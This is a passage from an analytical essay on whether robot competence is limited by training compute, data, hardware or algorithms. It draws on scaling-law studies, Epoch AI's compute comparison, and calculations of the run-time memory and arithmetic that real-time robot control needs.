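This view depends on the compute figure, which is the least secure. All 24 compute curves come from a single paper, which varied how many times its models went through their training data, and 20 of them concern fine-tuning, the adaptation of an already trained model. The largest run used 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a five-thousandth of the compute used to train π0.5. The 95% confidence interval for the average exponent runs from 0.093 to 0.189. If the failure rate has no floor, a tenfold cut in failures would therefore take between 200,000 and 57 billion times as much compute.

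Even so, the average exponent of 0.141 suggests that a hundredfold increase in compute would cut failures roughly in half. Epoch AI found that the largest robotics models use about 1% of frontier training compute, so robotics laboratories could in principle make that increase soon. The best success rate in each comparison averaged 67%, so a typical robot would go from failing about a third of the time to about a sixth. That would be real progress, but the robot would still be too unreliable to leave unsupervised around hazards such as a hot pan.

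Extra data reduces failures more slowly in unfamiliar settings. On tasks that resembled the training data, the data exponent averaged 0.389, so halving the failure rate takes six times the data. On unfamiliar tasks it averaged 0.155, so halving the rate takes 87 times the data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) finds that failures fall as a power law in the amount of data on three manipulation tasks, including peg insertion. It also finds that the data needed grows exponentially as the tolerance tightens towards a limit. The same robot could therefore have a much higher threshold for threading a needle than for putting a pan on the hob.

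There is little doubt that robots perform better with more training. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, used tests designed for statistical confidence and found that performance rises predictably with the scale and diversity of training. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), success on real robots kept rising as the training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

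### Curves for prediction error

Testing a robot hundreds of times at every scale is slow, so researchers usually fit scaling laws to loss, a model's error at predicting its data. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024; accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025) used 8.6 years of human play from *Bleeding Edge*, a fast four-against-four video game, and 14 days of people operating a robot arm. Some models learned to predict the next image and others the player's next action. The best achievable loss followed the formula above, with loss in place of failures. The researchers then trained a model with ten times more compute than any used for the fit, and its loss was close to the prediction.

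This is good evidence that such curves can be extrapolated, but only by a factor of ten, and the example above needed a factor of at least ten thousand. The curves also differ a lot between set-ups. With the same architecture and 10¹⁹ FLOP of compute, the best model size was 110 million parameters for predicting images and 11 million for predicting actions. Sartor and Thompson put the exponents from this study between 0.03 and 0.31. A forecaster has to measure the exponent for each method rather than look up one for "acting in the world".

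The loss curve is useful for this forecast only if loss also predicts success at the task. Pearce and colleagues reanalysed results from Atari games and the dungeon game NetHack and found correlations stronger than −0.94 between loss and game score. Those games are far simpler than a kitchen, but driving is a more demanding test.

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of human driving recorded by Waymo, the driverless-car company. They trained 84 models, ranging from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, at seven compute budgets. Each model was given five seconds of traffic and predicted the next eleven. Loss fell as a power law plus a constant.

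They then had the models drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible paths, chose one and drove the first tenth of a second of it. A run failed if the car caused a collision or travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. Failures fell as training compute rose, much as loss did. Baniodeh and colleagues warn that their compute budgets span a little over two orders of magnitude, too short a range to establish a law for driving performance. They also did not count slow computation as a failure.

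Response time may be less of a problem in driving because, for the same training compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, and smaller models respond faster. If that holds for other physical tasks, a developer could use much more training compute and still have a model that fits in the vehicle. The advantage shrinks as compute grows, because the best size for a driving model rose about fourfold with every tenfold increase in compute.

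Very large models may also be usable for robot manipulation. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attached the same kind of movement generator to general vision-language models of between 2 billion and 552 billion parameters. On LIBERO-PRO, which tests how well robot skills carry over to changed conditions, the largest model succeeded 45.1% of the time and the smaller ones at most 31.3%. The largest model took 216 milliseconds to produce a chunk of movements, which is half the time an egg takes to fall from the counter.

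*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) provides the most direct measurement for robots. RoboJEPA is a family of world models, which predict what the cameras will see if the robot makes a given movement. The robot considers many sequences of movements and picks the one whose predicted result looks most like a picture of the goal. The models have 22 million to 8 billion parameters and took 2 × 10¹⁹ to 9.5 × 10²² FLOP to train.

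Zholus and colleagues fitted several formulas to the models of up to 2 billion parameters and used them to predict the error of the two larger ones. The ordinary power law missed by two to three times as much as a version whose exponent changes with compute. Both misses were small and the two curves nearly agree over the measured range, but they have different floors, meaning the error that would remain however much compute was used. On data from real robots, the floor is 0.182 on the study's error scale under the ordinary law and 0.218 under the more accurate version. Reaching an error of 0.20 would therefore take about 10²⁵ FLOP under the ordinary law, but would be impossible with any amount of compute under the other.

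### GEN-0 and the jump at 7 billion parameters

If ability arrives suddenly at some scale, a forecaster could look for the jump instead of extending a curve. The best-known claim of such a jump in robots is in Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a blog post from November 2025. GEN-0 is a family of robot models trained on 270,000 hours of recordings of objects being handled in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The post reports a "phase transition" with model size, usually placed at 7 billion parameters, and suggests that physical intelligence may have "a higher activation threshold in terms of compute" than abstract reasoning.

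These figures come from the maker. The claimed transition is in the error in predicting the next action on a task held out of training, not in how often robots succeed. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 billion and 7 billion continued to improve, so the change could lie anywhere between 1 billion and 6 billion parameters. The post gives compute only relative to the 7-billion-parameter model, so outsiders can't derive a threshold in FLOP.

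An ordinary scaling law could produce the same picture. Baniodeh and colleagues write loss as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of data, and the other letters are fitted constants. If *N* stays fixed while the data grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the loss levels off at *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ. Small models level off sooner and at a higher loss, with no sudden change at any size. Generalist AI compares the stalling to "ossification", in which a model loses its capacity to learn more. That would be a different effect, but the post doesn't fit the ordinary law to rule it out.

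In April 2026, Generalist AI reported that average success on a few simple tasks, such as folding boxes, was 19% without pretraining, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for its successor, GEN-1. GEN-1 had roughly twice GEN-0's data, more compute and several new algorithms. At Sartor and Thompson's average exponent for data, cutting failures from 36% to 1% would take over 400,000 times as much data. Either that exponent is badly wrong for these models, or most of the improvement came from the added compute and the new algorithms. The company credits both scale and algorithms but doesn't separate their effects, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from compute.

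### How a smooth curve can look like a jump

Suppose a recipe has 20 steps and a robot ruins the dish if it gets any of them wrong. If it fails 20% of steps, it completes the recipe about 1% of the time. If its failure rate per step halves to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, it completes the recipe 12%, 36% and 60% of the time. The robot's improvement per step is regular, but someone who counts only finished dishes sees it go quite quickly from almost never finishing the recipe to often finishing it.

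A pass mark has a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a score that rises steadily with the logarithm of scale. If a test reports only whether the score exceeds the pass mark, the result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses it.

Researchers disagree about whether language models gain abilities suddenly at a certain scale. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities stay at chance until models reach a certain scale and then improve sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the sharpness can come from all-or-nothing metrics and disappears with smoother ones. But *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks, including modular arithmetic, on which changing the metric does not remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the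 Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on the probability they gave to the right answer, which changes smoothly, and still found that performance rose sharply once training loss fell below a certain value.

The evidence from robots is mixed in the same way. Sartor and Thompson found that success started at zero and appeared only with scale in 10 of 125 comparisons of model size and 18 of 275 comparisons of data. They suspect that researchers under-report tasks on which every model fails. In August, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced that its DYNA-2 model improves "smoothly and predictably" with more video of people at work. According to the newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the average success rate on 14 tasks was 20% with a thousand hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. On one task, turning a key in a lockbox, success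 was 0% up to 100,000 hours and 90% at a million. These figures also come from the model's maker.

In a simulated kitchen, RoboJEPA models could move a robot arm to a target after about 10²⁰ FLOP of training, do so while holding an object after 3 × 10²⁰, and get around an obstacle after about 10²¹. None could push an object towards a target until about 10²² FLOP. But on a real robot, even very small models sometimes succeeded at grasping and lifting, and larger models generally succeeded more often.

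Those thresholds depended on the training method. When the models were trained to predict only two steps ahead, larger ones were not reliably better at getting around the obstacle. The clear trend appeared after Zholus and colleagues extended the training to ten steps. These are also not thresholds for real-time competence, since the robot takes several seconds to plan.

Forecasters can use a scaling law to predict when loss will reach a given value, but not which value a new skill requires. Every RoboJEPA model trained with less than 10²² FLOP scored zero on pushing, so there was no success curve to extend. Loss fell as the scaling law predicted across these models, but forecasters could have used it to predict when pushing would begin only if they already knew how low it had to fall.

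## The view that something other than compute is scarce

Some of the richest robotics laboratories use far less compute than they could get. They would presumably use more if compute were what held robots back. On the third view, another input limits them first. Supporters disagree about whether that input is data to learn from, bodies with good enough hands and senses, or algorithms that learn more from each example.

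### A hundredfold gap

The evidence that robotics has compute to spare comes mainly from an August 2025 comparison by Epoch AI. Its researchers gathered models for manipulation (handling objects) that had been tested on real robots, and estimated the training compute of 26 of them. They fitted one trend line to the 14 that ranked among the five largest when they were released, and another to the largest AI models of any kind since 2018. On 6 August 2025, the robot line stood at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1% of the general line's 2 × 10²⁶.

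The 90% interval for the robot line alone runs from about 6 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gap could be anywhere from twentyfold to four-hundredfold. Both lines rose between four- and fivefold a year, and at that pace a hundredfold gap puts robotics about three years behind.

Much of the compute in the robot totals went into training on text and images. Epoch AI counts all the training a model's parameters ever received if those parameters affect what the robot does. The total for RT-2, a 2023 robot model from Google DeepMind, therefore includes the compute used to train the vision-language model it was built on and the two earlier models that went into that one. Epoch AI also examined robot-specific training separately for ten of the 26 models. The largest amount was about 10²³ FLOP, for Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5, or roughly a two-thousandth of the general trend.

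Epoch AI's rule leaves out compute that developers spend on simulations or on generating training data. The dataset also omits many models whose makers disclosed too little for an estimate within 1.5 orders of magnitude. One of these is Gemini Robotics, which Google DeepMind, a company with one of the largest compute budgets, built on its general Gemini models. The rule would count all of the training for those Gemini models, so the true gap in total compute could be much smaller than the dataset shows, though the gap in robot-specific training probably isn't. Epoch AI searched papers and industry news up to July 2025 and found no convincing evidence of larger runs than those it reported.

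Many of the strongest manipulation models come from companies that train far larger models for other purposes. Epoch AI infers that these companies could have put more compute into robotics but didn't because they couldn't yet use it effectively. It suggests that scarce data and hardware constraints may both be responsible, and bases its conclusion about data on correspondence with robotics experts and on public talks. The inference is reasonable, but the companies may have had other reasons. Robots may earn less than chatbots. A larger model might also respond too slowly to control a moving arm, in which case compute would still be the limit, but at run time rather than in training.

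Epoch AI does not seem to have updated the comparison. None of the ten analyses it posted in *Data Insights* between 18 September and 3 December 2026 covers it. Newer robot models give mixed evidence. The RoboJEPA models fall well within the old range, but the largest ScaleVLA model starts from a very large general model, and under Epoch AI's rule all of that model's training compute would count toward the total.

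### Data, and what it has to cover

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, measures the shortage of robot data in years. *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) compares robots with the large models that learn from the internet. According to an abstract for a talk at NYU, the words and images used to train a large vision-language model come to about 100,000 years when converted into time. GEN-0's 270,000 hours of recordings, a very large collection by the standards of robotics, come to 31 years, less than one three-thousandth as much. The comparison is loose, since nobody knows how much reading is worth an hour of handling objects, and nobody has shown that a robot needs as much data as a language model. But the gap is so large that it would remain even if the comparison were off by a wide margin.

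A shortage of data should show up most clearly in places and tasks that the data doesn't cover. That is roughly what Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, found when they surveyed autonomous robots for Epoch AI. They rated the best available robot on each of 14 tasks:

| Rating, February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In production use | Picking and placing varied items in warehouses; underwater inspection |
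| In pilot use | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

They identify the main bottleneck as transfer, which means succeeding with new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. Robots do well where people can design the surroundings to suit them, as in a warehouse, or where small errors do no harm. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. In most of the demonstrations they reviewed, the robot's makers had tuned it for one task in one setting. Laundry and tidying were exceptions, with some evidence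 of success in unfamiliar homes.

Rivière and Denain do not consider speed the main obstacle. Robots typically took three to ten times as long as people, but a slow robot can fold laundry while its owner is out. That reasoning doesn't apply to time-sensitive tasks such as cooking, but the survey found that speed was already adequate there. A robot called Zippy cooks at about 60% of human speed once people have peeled and cut the ingredients. However, no robot had shown that it could learn a new recipe from a few demonstrations.

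However, more than one shortage could cause poor transfer. More varied data might fix it, but so might a larger model or a better way of learning. To find out which is lacking, researchers have to vary one while holding the others fixed.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) comes closer to doing so than most work on robots. The electronics company Xiaomi assembled over 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers and cameras, which people can use almost anywhere without a robot. The supply had grown quickly since February, when the company's in-house data for *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) consisted of 338 hours of taking Lego apart and 400 hours of folding towels.

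The researchers trained a model with 5.1 billion parameters on about 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of the recordings. With the two smaller amounts, its error on recordings it hadn't seen fell at first and then rose as training continued, a sign that it had begun to memorise its examples. More compute on the same data made the model worse, which is strong evidence of a data shortage. With 10,000 hours or more, the error kept falling. They also trained models with 2.6 billion and 10.5 billion parameters on the full 20,000 hours, and size affected the error less than the amount of data did. They concluded that data volume was probably the "primary bottleneck".

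Their tests on real robots support that conclusion less well. After further training on robot data, the models attempted four jobs, including putting away shoes and tidying a sofa, in rooms and with objects that were new to them. A model trained without the hand-held recordings succeeded 26% of the time. With 2,500 hours of recordings the rate was 53%, and with 20,000 it was 75%. With 20,000 hours, the small, medium and large models succeeded 61%, 75% and 79% of the time. Eight times the data therefore cut the failure rate from 47% to 25%, and only four times the parameters cut it by about the same proportion, from 39% to 21%.

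The researchers also used only a fifth of their recordings in these experiments because they didn't have the compute for more. Xiaomi's shortage had therefore shifted from data at 5,000 hours to compute by 20,000 hours.

Broad data seems to help with transfer. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* scored 57.1% on multi-step tasks that appeared in its training and 32.1% on those that didn't. The previous overall leader, ABot-M0.6, scored 48.3% and 7.9%. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* had a much larger lead on the unfamiliar tasks, although the two models differ in design as well as data. It also adapts to new jobs with fairly little additional data. On four jobs absent from its robot data, such as refilling a printer, it succeeded 75% of the time after an average of nine hours of demonstrations per job, compared with 40% for π0.5. With four times as many demonstrations,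 *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reached 85%.

### Buying data with compute

Someone who still thinks compute is the limit can reply that compute can turn raw recordings into usable data. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of recordings were of little use without descriptions of what happened in each clip, and there were far too many hours for people to label by hand. A general vision-language model labelled all of them in about two weeks.

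Compute can also produce training examples. Nvidia used its Cosmos models, which generate video of how a scene might develop, to make training data for GR00T-N1, a predecessor of GR00T-N1.5. The largest Cosmos model took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 20 times the total that Epoch AI gives for GR00T-N1. Epoch AI's rule excludes compute used to make data, so the 1% figure omits the compute that matters for testing this reply.

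Ordinary video is another source of training data. Dyna Robotics's results with up to a million hours of video of people working suggest that a robot can learn a good deal by watching. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that some video-generation models are beginning to learn how the physical world works, though it calls their move into physical spaces early. Processing that much video takes a lot of compute, so a laboratory that switches from robot recordings to video partly exchanges a shortage of data for a shortage of compute.

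According to Rivière and Denain, skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably for navigation than for manipulation, partly because a robot that only moves around doesn't have to manage contact forces. A simulated street is useful practice for driving, but practice at handling eggs requires a simulator that reproduces how real eggs crack.

Goldberg, who is affiliated with the robotics company Ambi Robotics, favours getting the data from robots at work. Conventional engineering would make robots useful enough to sell, and they would then record examples as they worked for customers. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over whether to rely on this kind of engineering or on collecting more data to train humanoid robots. If Goldberg is right, progress depends on how many robots companies can sell, and a hundredfold increase in compute would do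 little to speed it up.

### Hands and touch

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, argues that most of the new data is the wrong kind. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he predicts that humanoid robots of the current design will not become dexterous, however many billions investors spend on training them. He says the human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch (reported in Fortune, 2025), and video does not record what they sense. According to a summary of his argument in Robotics and Automation News (2025), speech recognition, image labelling and language models all succeeded with the help of carefully engineered front ends that put the raw data into a usable form. Humanoid programs that learn from video lack the raw touch and force data.

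In the scaling law from the previous section, a missing sense would raise the floor *E*. If a robot cannot feel an egg slipping, a larger model can only guess from what it sees.

Robot bodies also improve more slowly than chips, and nothing in mechanics has improved at close to the rate of the computers in Moravec's forecast. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that today's machines may be about four times as large as they need to be for the loads they move, which leaves room for perhaps a fourfold fall in price. Rivière and Denain write that the best four-legged robots run for at most two hours on a battery.

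Robots have already done some tasks that seemed to need touch. The designer of a set of test tasks for humanoids included turning a key and spreading peanut butter because he thought both would require force sensing. Robots from Physical Intelligence then did both with cameras alone. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he says he "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers can do, and that more video demonstrations were apparently enough.

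The way these robots learn gives a more general reason to doubt that their bodies are the limit. An operator steers the robot through the task hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings. Each successful demonstration shows that the robot's body, including its cameras and grippers, can do the task when a person is in control, so whatever the robot lacks when it works alone is in its software.

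Brooks seems to have underestimated what robots can do without touch, but he may still be right that they need it to work reliably. The robots succeeded on only about 52% of attempts across the tasks Physical Intelligence tried from the set. Rivière and Denain put the key-turning at about a fifth of human speed, with no evidence that it works on other locks. Demonstrations also exist only for tasks that an operator can do by controlling the robot, which probably excludes catching an egg.

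### A missing algorithm

GEN-0's recordings last about as long as 46 years of a person's waking life. Robots trained on such collections still can't fry an egg in a friend's kitchen, which a teenager can do after far fewer waking hours. The teenager's hours aren't equivalent to recorded ones, because the teenager has a sense of touch and chose their own actions. Still, the comparison suggests that people learn much more from each hour than robots do. If so, the scarce input is an algorithm that learns more from each hour of data.

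Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like learning, argues that the hardware for such an algorithm is already on sale. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, asks how much compute it would take to run a machine that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, about three years after the method becomes widely known. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 would be enough for human speed. The estimate starts from Carlsmith's count of signals in the brain and cuts it down:

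- The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and each carries between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second.
- Each signal needs about 1 FLOP, where Carlsmith allowed up to 100. On one account that Byrnes finds plausible, a neuron combines its inputs with little more than logical ANDs and ORs.
- The brain therefore does the equivalent of at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The PC's graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 4090, performs 8.3 × 10¹³.

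Byrnes calls 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper bound, because a programmer who understood the brain's method wouldn't need to imitate its neurons. In the same way, a laptop can multiply two numbers vastly faster directly than by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator. Byrnes thinks skipping the imitation could lower the requirement by a factor of about 100, though he admits he gives no justification for the number.

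The machine must also store its knowledge and read it quickly enough. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain holds no more than about 10 gigabytes of learned information. He reasoned that a compressed GPT-3 would take up 100 gigabytes and hold perhaps 100 times as much knowledge of its kind as any person does, and that this kind of knowledge fills about a tenth of the cortex. The card can read 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second. A reader then reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, and Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes. That is more than the card's memory can hold, but he kept his headline odds, partly because he expects most stored knowledge to be inactive at any moment.

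Jacob Cannell, whose ranking of brains and networks by compute appeared earlier, objected that the card reaches its rated speed only on dense blocks of arithmetic. Brain signals are sparse, so most of that arithmetic would be multiplication by zero, and Cannell put the real requirement nearer 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He also argued that a network with 10¹⁴ synapses would need about 100 such cards just to read its connections fast enough. Byrnes replied that GPT-3 seems to get at least as much thinking out of each FLOP as the brain does, so he doubts that the brain has so many synapses in order to save computation. The dispute hardly matters for a laboratory, which can easily buy a hundred gaming cards, but it matters more for a robot because it couldn't carry them.

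Byrnes's figures imply that training need not take much compute either. A person who becomes an engineer at 20 has used about 20 times as much computation as a year of engineering takes. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s comes to 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for π0.5, a robot model that puts away dishes. If brain and chip operations are at all comparable, π0.5 has had about as much training compute as a young adult who can drive and cook.

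One objection is that people don't start from nothing, because evolution did some of the training. Byrnes thinks a small team of programmers could probably find most of what evolution contributed by trial and error. That may be true of science, which evolution never selected for, but it is harder to believe about movement. A foal walks within hours of birth, too soon to have learned how from experience.

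Byrnes's estimate also does not show that a better algorithm is needed. If the hardware is sufficient and the ability is missing, the software must be lacking, but software includes the parameters that a model learns in training. His figure is equally consistent with a good algorithm that has had too little data. He separately suspects the algorithm because people still outperform AI at "not knowing how to do a task, and then figuring it out". Some recent evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in July in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, and the first results suggested that they struggle to learn from experience.

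The main evidence against a missing algorithm is general models, which developers built by scaling up familiar methods. Models such as GPT-6 Astra, which learned mostly from text and images, can now control robots without any robot-specific training, and Anthropic has found that the strongest can help a specialised robot model with tasks it can't do alone. This also weakens the argument that data is scarce, since much of what a robot needs to know about an unfamiliar kitchen evidently exists outside robot recordings. The hundredfold gap in Epoch AI's comparison doesn't apply to a robot that GPT-6 Astra controls, because Epoch AI's counting rule gives that robot the training compute of a frontier model. But GPT-6 Astra is still very slow at physical tasks, and neither more robot data nor a better sense of touch would obviously fix that.

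## How much computation acting in time requires

If general models are too slow to control robots well, the obvious remedy is more run-time compute. Engineers can calculate how much compute a particular model needs to run at a required speed, but calculating how much a task needs is much harder before anyone has built a model that can do it.

### From parameters to operations per second

Language models, and the robot models built like them, work in tokens. For each token, the model multiplies nearly every parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, which comes to about 2 FLOP per parameter. The required rate of computation is therefore

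*R* = 2 × *N* × *T* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *T* is the number of tokens per decision and *D* is the number of decisions per second. The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which is small when the text is short.

A model with 7 billion parameters that writes 100 tokens per decision and makes 10 decisions a second needs 2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 100 × 10 = 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, less than 5% of an A100 chip's capacity. At 83 decisions a second, or one every 12 milliseconds, it needs 1.16 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. That is slightly more than Moravec's figure for the whole brain, if an instruction counts as a FLOP, and a little over a third of the A100's capacity.

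*ActionFlow* (2025) reports that vision-language-action models typically make 3 to 5 decisions a second on the small chips that robots carry, while smooth movement requires 20 to 30. They fall short even though, by the count above, hardware should not be a problem.

### Reading the model from memory

The formula omits the time a chip spends reading the model's parameters from memory. The chip has to bring all of them to its arithmetic units to produce a token, and it can't start the next token until it has finished the last one, because each token is part of the input for the next. Writing 100 tokens therefore means reading the whole model 100 times. At one byte per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 7 gigabytes, so making 10 decisions a second at 100 tokens each requires reading 7 gigabytes × 100 × 10 = 7 terabytes per second.

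Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, combines the two limits. For one user on one chip,

time per token = the larger of *pN*/*B* and 2*N*/*C*

where *p* is the number of bytes per parameter, *B* is the memory speed and *C* is the arithmetic speed. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, list both speeds for five Nvidia chips. The last two columns below apply them to the 7-billion-parameter model.

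| Chip | Arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Decisions a second that arithmetic allows | Decisions a second that memory allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor (for robots) | 400 | 0.27 | 286 | 0.4 |
| RTX 4090 (for gaming PCs) | 165 | 1.0 | 118 | 1.4 |
| A100 (for data centres) | 312 | 2.0 | 223 | 2.9 |
| H100 (for data centres) | 989 | 3.4 | 706 | 4.8 |
| B100 (for data centres) | 1,750 | 8.0 | 1,250 | 11.4 |

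The Jetson Thor does more arithmetic per second than the A100, but its memory is so slow that it would make only one decision every 2.6 seconds. Only the B100 reaches ten decisions a second in theory, and it may fall short in practice, because a carefully tuned program on an RTX 4090 reached 73% to 83% of the speed Jiang and colleagues calculated. Making 83 decisions a second would require memory that delivers 58 terabytes a second, seven times what the B100's can.

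Data centres serve many users at once, so they can read the model's parameters once to produce a token for each of them. This makes tokens cheaper but doesn't deliver them faster to any one user. It also doesn't help a robot running its own model, which has only one request to process at a time.

A developer can also split the model across several chips, so that each reads only a part. The chips then have to exchange partial results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes longer as the number of chips grows. With Erdil's simplest formula for this delay, a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers runs fastest on about six H100s, which produce a token every 0.7 milliseconds, enough for 14 decisions a second. Beyond six, the extra communication takes more time than the shared reading saves, so no number of H100s would reach 83 decisions a second. Real services were slower: in 2024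 the fastest commercial service that Erdil cites for Llama 3 8B on Nvidia chips produced about 400 tokens a second, enough for four decisions.

According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a model's top speed rises roughly with the cube root of memory speed, so memory eight times as fast only doubles it. Engineers can also speed up generation by using chips with a different kind of memory, or by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check together. But the limit still applies when a model writes one token at a time, and a chip with more FLOP/s does not raise it.

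### Reading the camera images

Arithmetic can still be the limit, because a model must process its input as well as generate its output. In the set-up Jiang and colleagues studied for Physical Intelligence's π0 model, three camera images and an instruction come to 800 tokens. If the 7-billion-parameter model processed 800 input tokens before generating each 100 output tokens, *T* would be 900, and ten decisions a second would take 1.26 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, nine times the earlier figure. The memory requirement would hardly change, because a model can process all its input tokens together in one pass through the parameters.

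Researchers disagree about what limits the speed of robot models. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of models that run on robots, concludes that memory traffic is the main constraint. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) instead focuses on arithmetic, estimating how much the robot model π0.5 needs on a Jetson AGX Orin, an older robot chip. Assuming that 40% of the chip's rated speed is usable, π0.5 needs close to or more than the usable speed at 5 decisions a second, and far more at 10. Lee (2026), in *Beyond LLM Serving*, measured four robot models on a small server and two on-board chips, and found that the bottleneck differed between stages of the same model and could change from one chip to another. A run-time threshold therefore needs to specify at least memory speed as well as FLOP/s.

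### How design changes the requirement

The formula also takes the model's design as given, and designers have several ways to lower the requirement.

The simplest way to reduce the computation required is to have the model issue commands in chunks, though this slows its reactions. A robot that needs 50 commands a second and carries out 25 from each decision only has to decide twice a second. Planning further ahead takes little extra time. Jiang and colleagues calculate that going from 50 commands per decision to 250 adds only 11% to π0's response time on a B100.

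Computing time also depends on how the model generates movements. Fifty movements for a two-armed robot with 14 joints come to 700 numbers. A version of π0 that generated these numbers one at a time would take 328 milliseconds on a B100. π0 instead uses a separate network of 300 million parameters that starts from random movements and refines all 50 together in ten passes. By the same calculation, this takes 3.2 milliseconds, about a hundredth of the time.

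A third approach uses a large, slow model to plan and a small, fast controller to act. Suppose the 7-billion-parameter model makes one plan each second and a 100-million-parameter controller makes the 83 decisions each second, with 100 tokens per plan or decision. Together they need about 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, roughly a fortieth of what the large model would need to make every decision. The saving can be much smaller in practice. For π0 on a Jetson Thor, Jiang and colleagues calculate that limiting the large part to five updates a second lets the fast part run only 1.46 times as often, because it still has to process every new image. The approach also works only if the small controller can handle anything urgent. It can probably keep a pan level, but it may not be able to decide what to do when a child walks in.

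Developers can also avoid repeating work. A robot that keeps a long record of what it has seen may have to process the whole record again before each decision. Karlsson and Suzui (2026), in *CSR*, kept old entries unchanged and added new ones at the end, which lets the model reuse its earlier intermediate results. On a robot connected wirelessly to a nearby server, this cut the time a 235-billion-parameter model took to begin responding from 14.67 seconds to 0.56, with a record of 120,000 tokens.

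A robot can also use a remote computer. Jiang and colleagues calculate that π0 would take 53 milliseconds on a Jetson Thor on board and 28 milliseconds on a B100 reached over a 5G network. Over a slower 4G network to a distant data centre, it would take 273 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent on the network. The robot could send new images without waiting for earlier answers, which would raise the rate on that link from 3.7 decisions a second to 50. But each decision would still be based on images 273 milliseconds old, and in that time an egg that rolls off a kitchen counter falls more than a third of the way to the floor. The *D* in the formula doesn't include this delay, because it measures only how often a machine decides.

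### Games that do not wait

The formula does not predict *T*, the number of tokens a good decision takes, so researchers have to measure it. Several groups have done so using games that keep running while the model computes.

Wen and colleagues built the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, which has three games. In Freeway the player crosses lanes of traffic, in Snake apples appear and vanish, and in Overcooked the player makes soup with a partner who follows a separate script. Time is measured in generated tokens, from 4,000 to 32,000 per step, so that the results don't depend on hardware.

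Besides agents that plan at length, Wen and colleagues tested a reactive agent, which answers briefly at every step. A faster clock did not affect it, but harder versions of the games cut its score from 0.89 to 0.15. Their own method, AgileThinker, runs both kinds of agent at once. One model plans without interruption, and near the end of each step a second model picks a move using the current state of the game and the planner's unfinished reasoning. AgileThinker scored 0.90 at the slowest pace and 0.58 at the fastest, where an agent that only planned scored 0.05. On the hardest games, with 8,000 tokens per step, AgileThinker scored 0.50.

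Wen and colleagues then repeated the test in real time, with a step every six minutes. AgileThinker scored 0.88 on Freeway, against 0.24 for the reactive agent and 0.12 for the planner. On Snake its lead over the reactive agent was much smaller, 0.45 to 0.37. The extra compute needed to run two models does not seem to be the main reason for AgileThinker's advantage. In a further test with limited throughput, its Freeway score fell only from 0.84 to 0.72, and its Snake score rose slightly.

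Generating 32,000 tokens takes 25 minutes at the speed Wen and colleagues measured. An agent that needed that many tokens for each move and had to move every second would have to generate them 1,500 times as fast.

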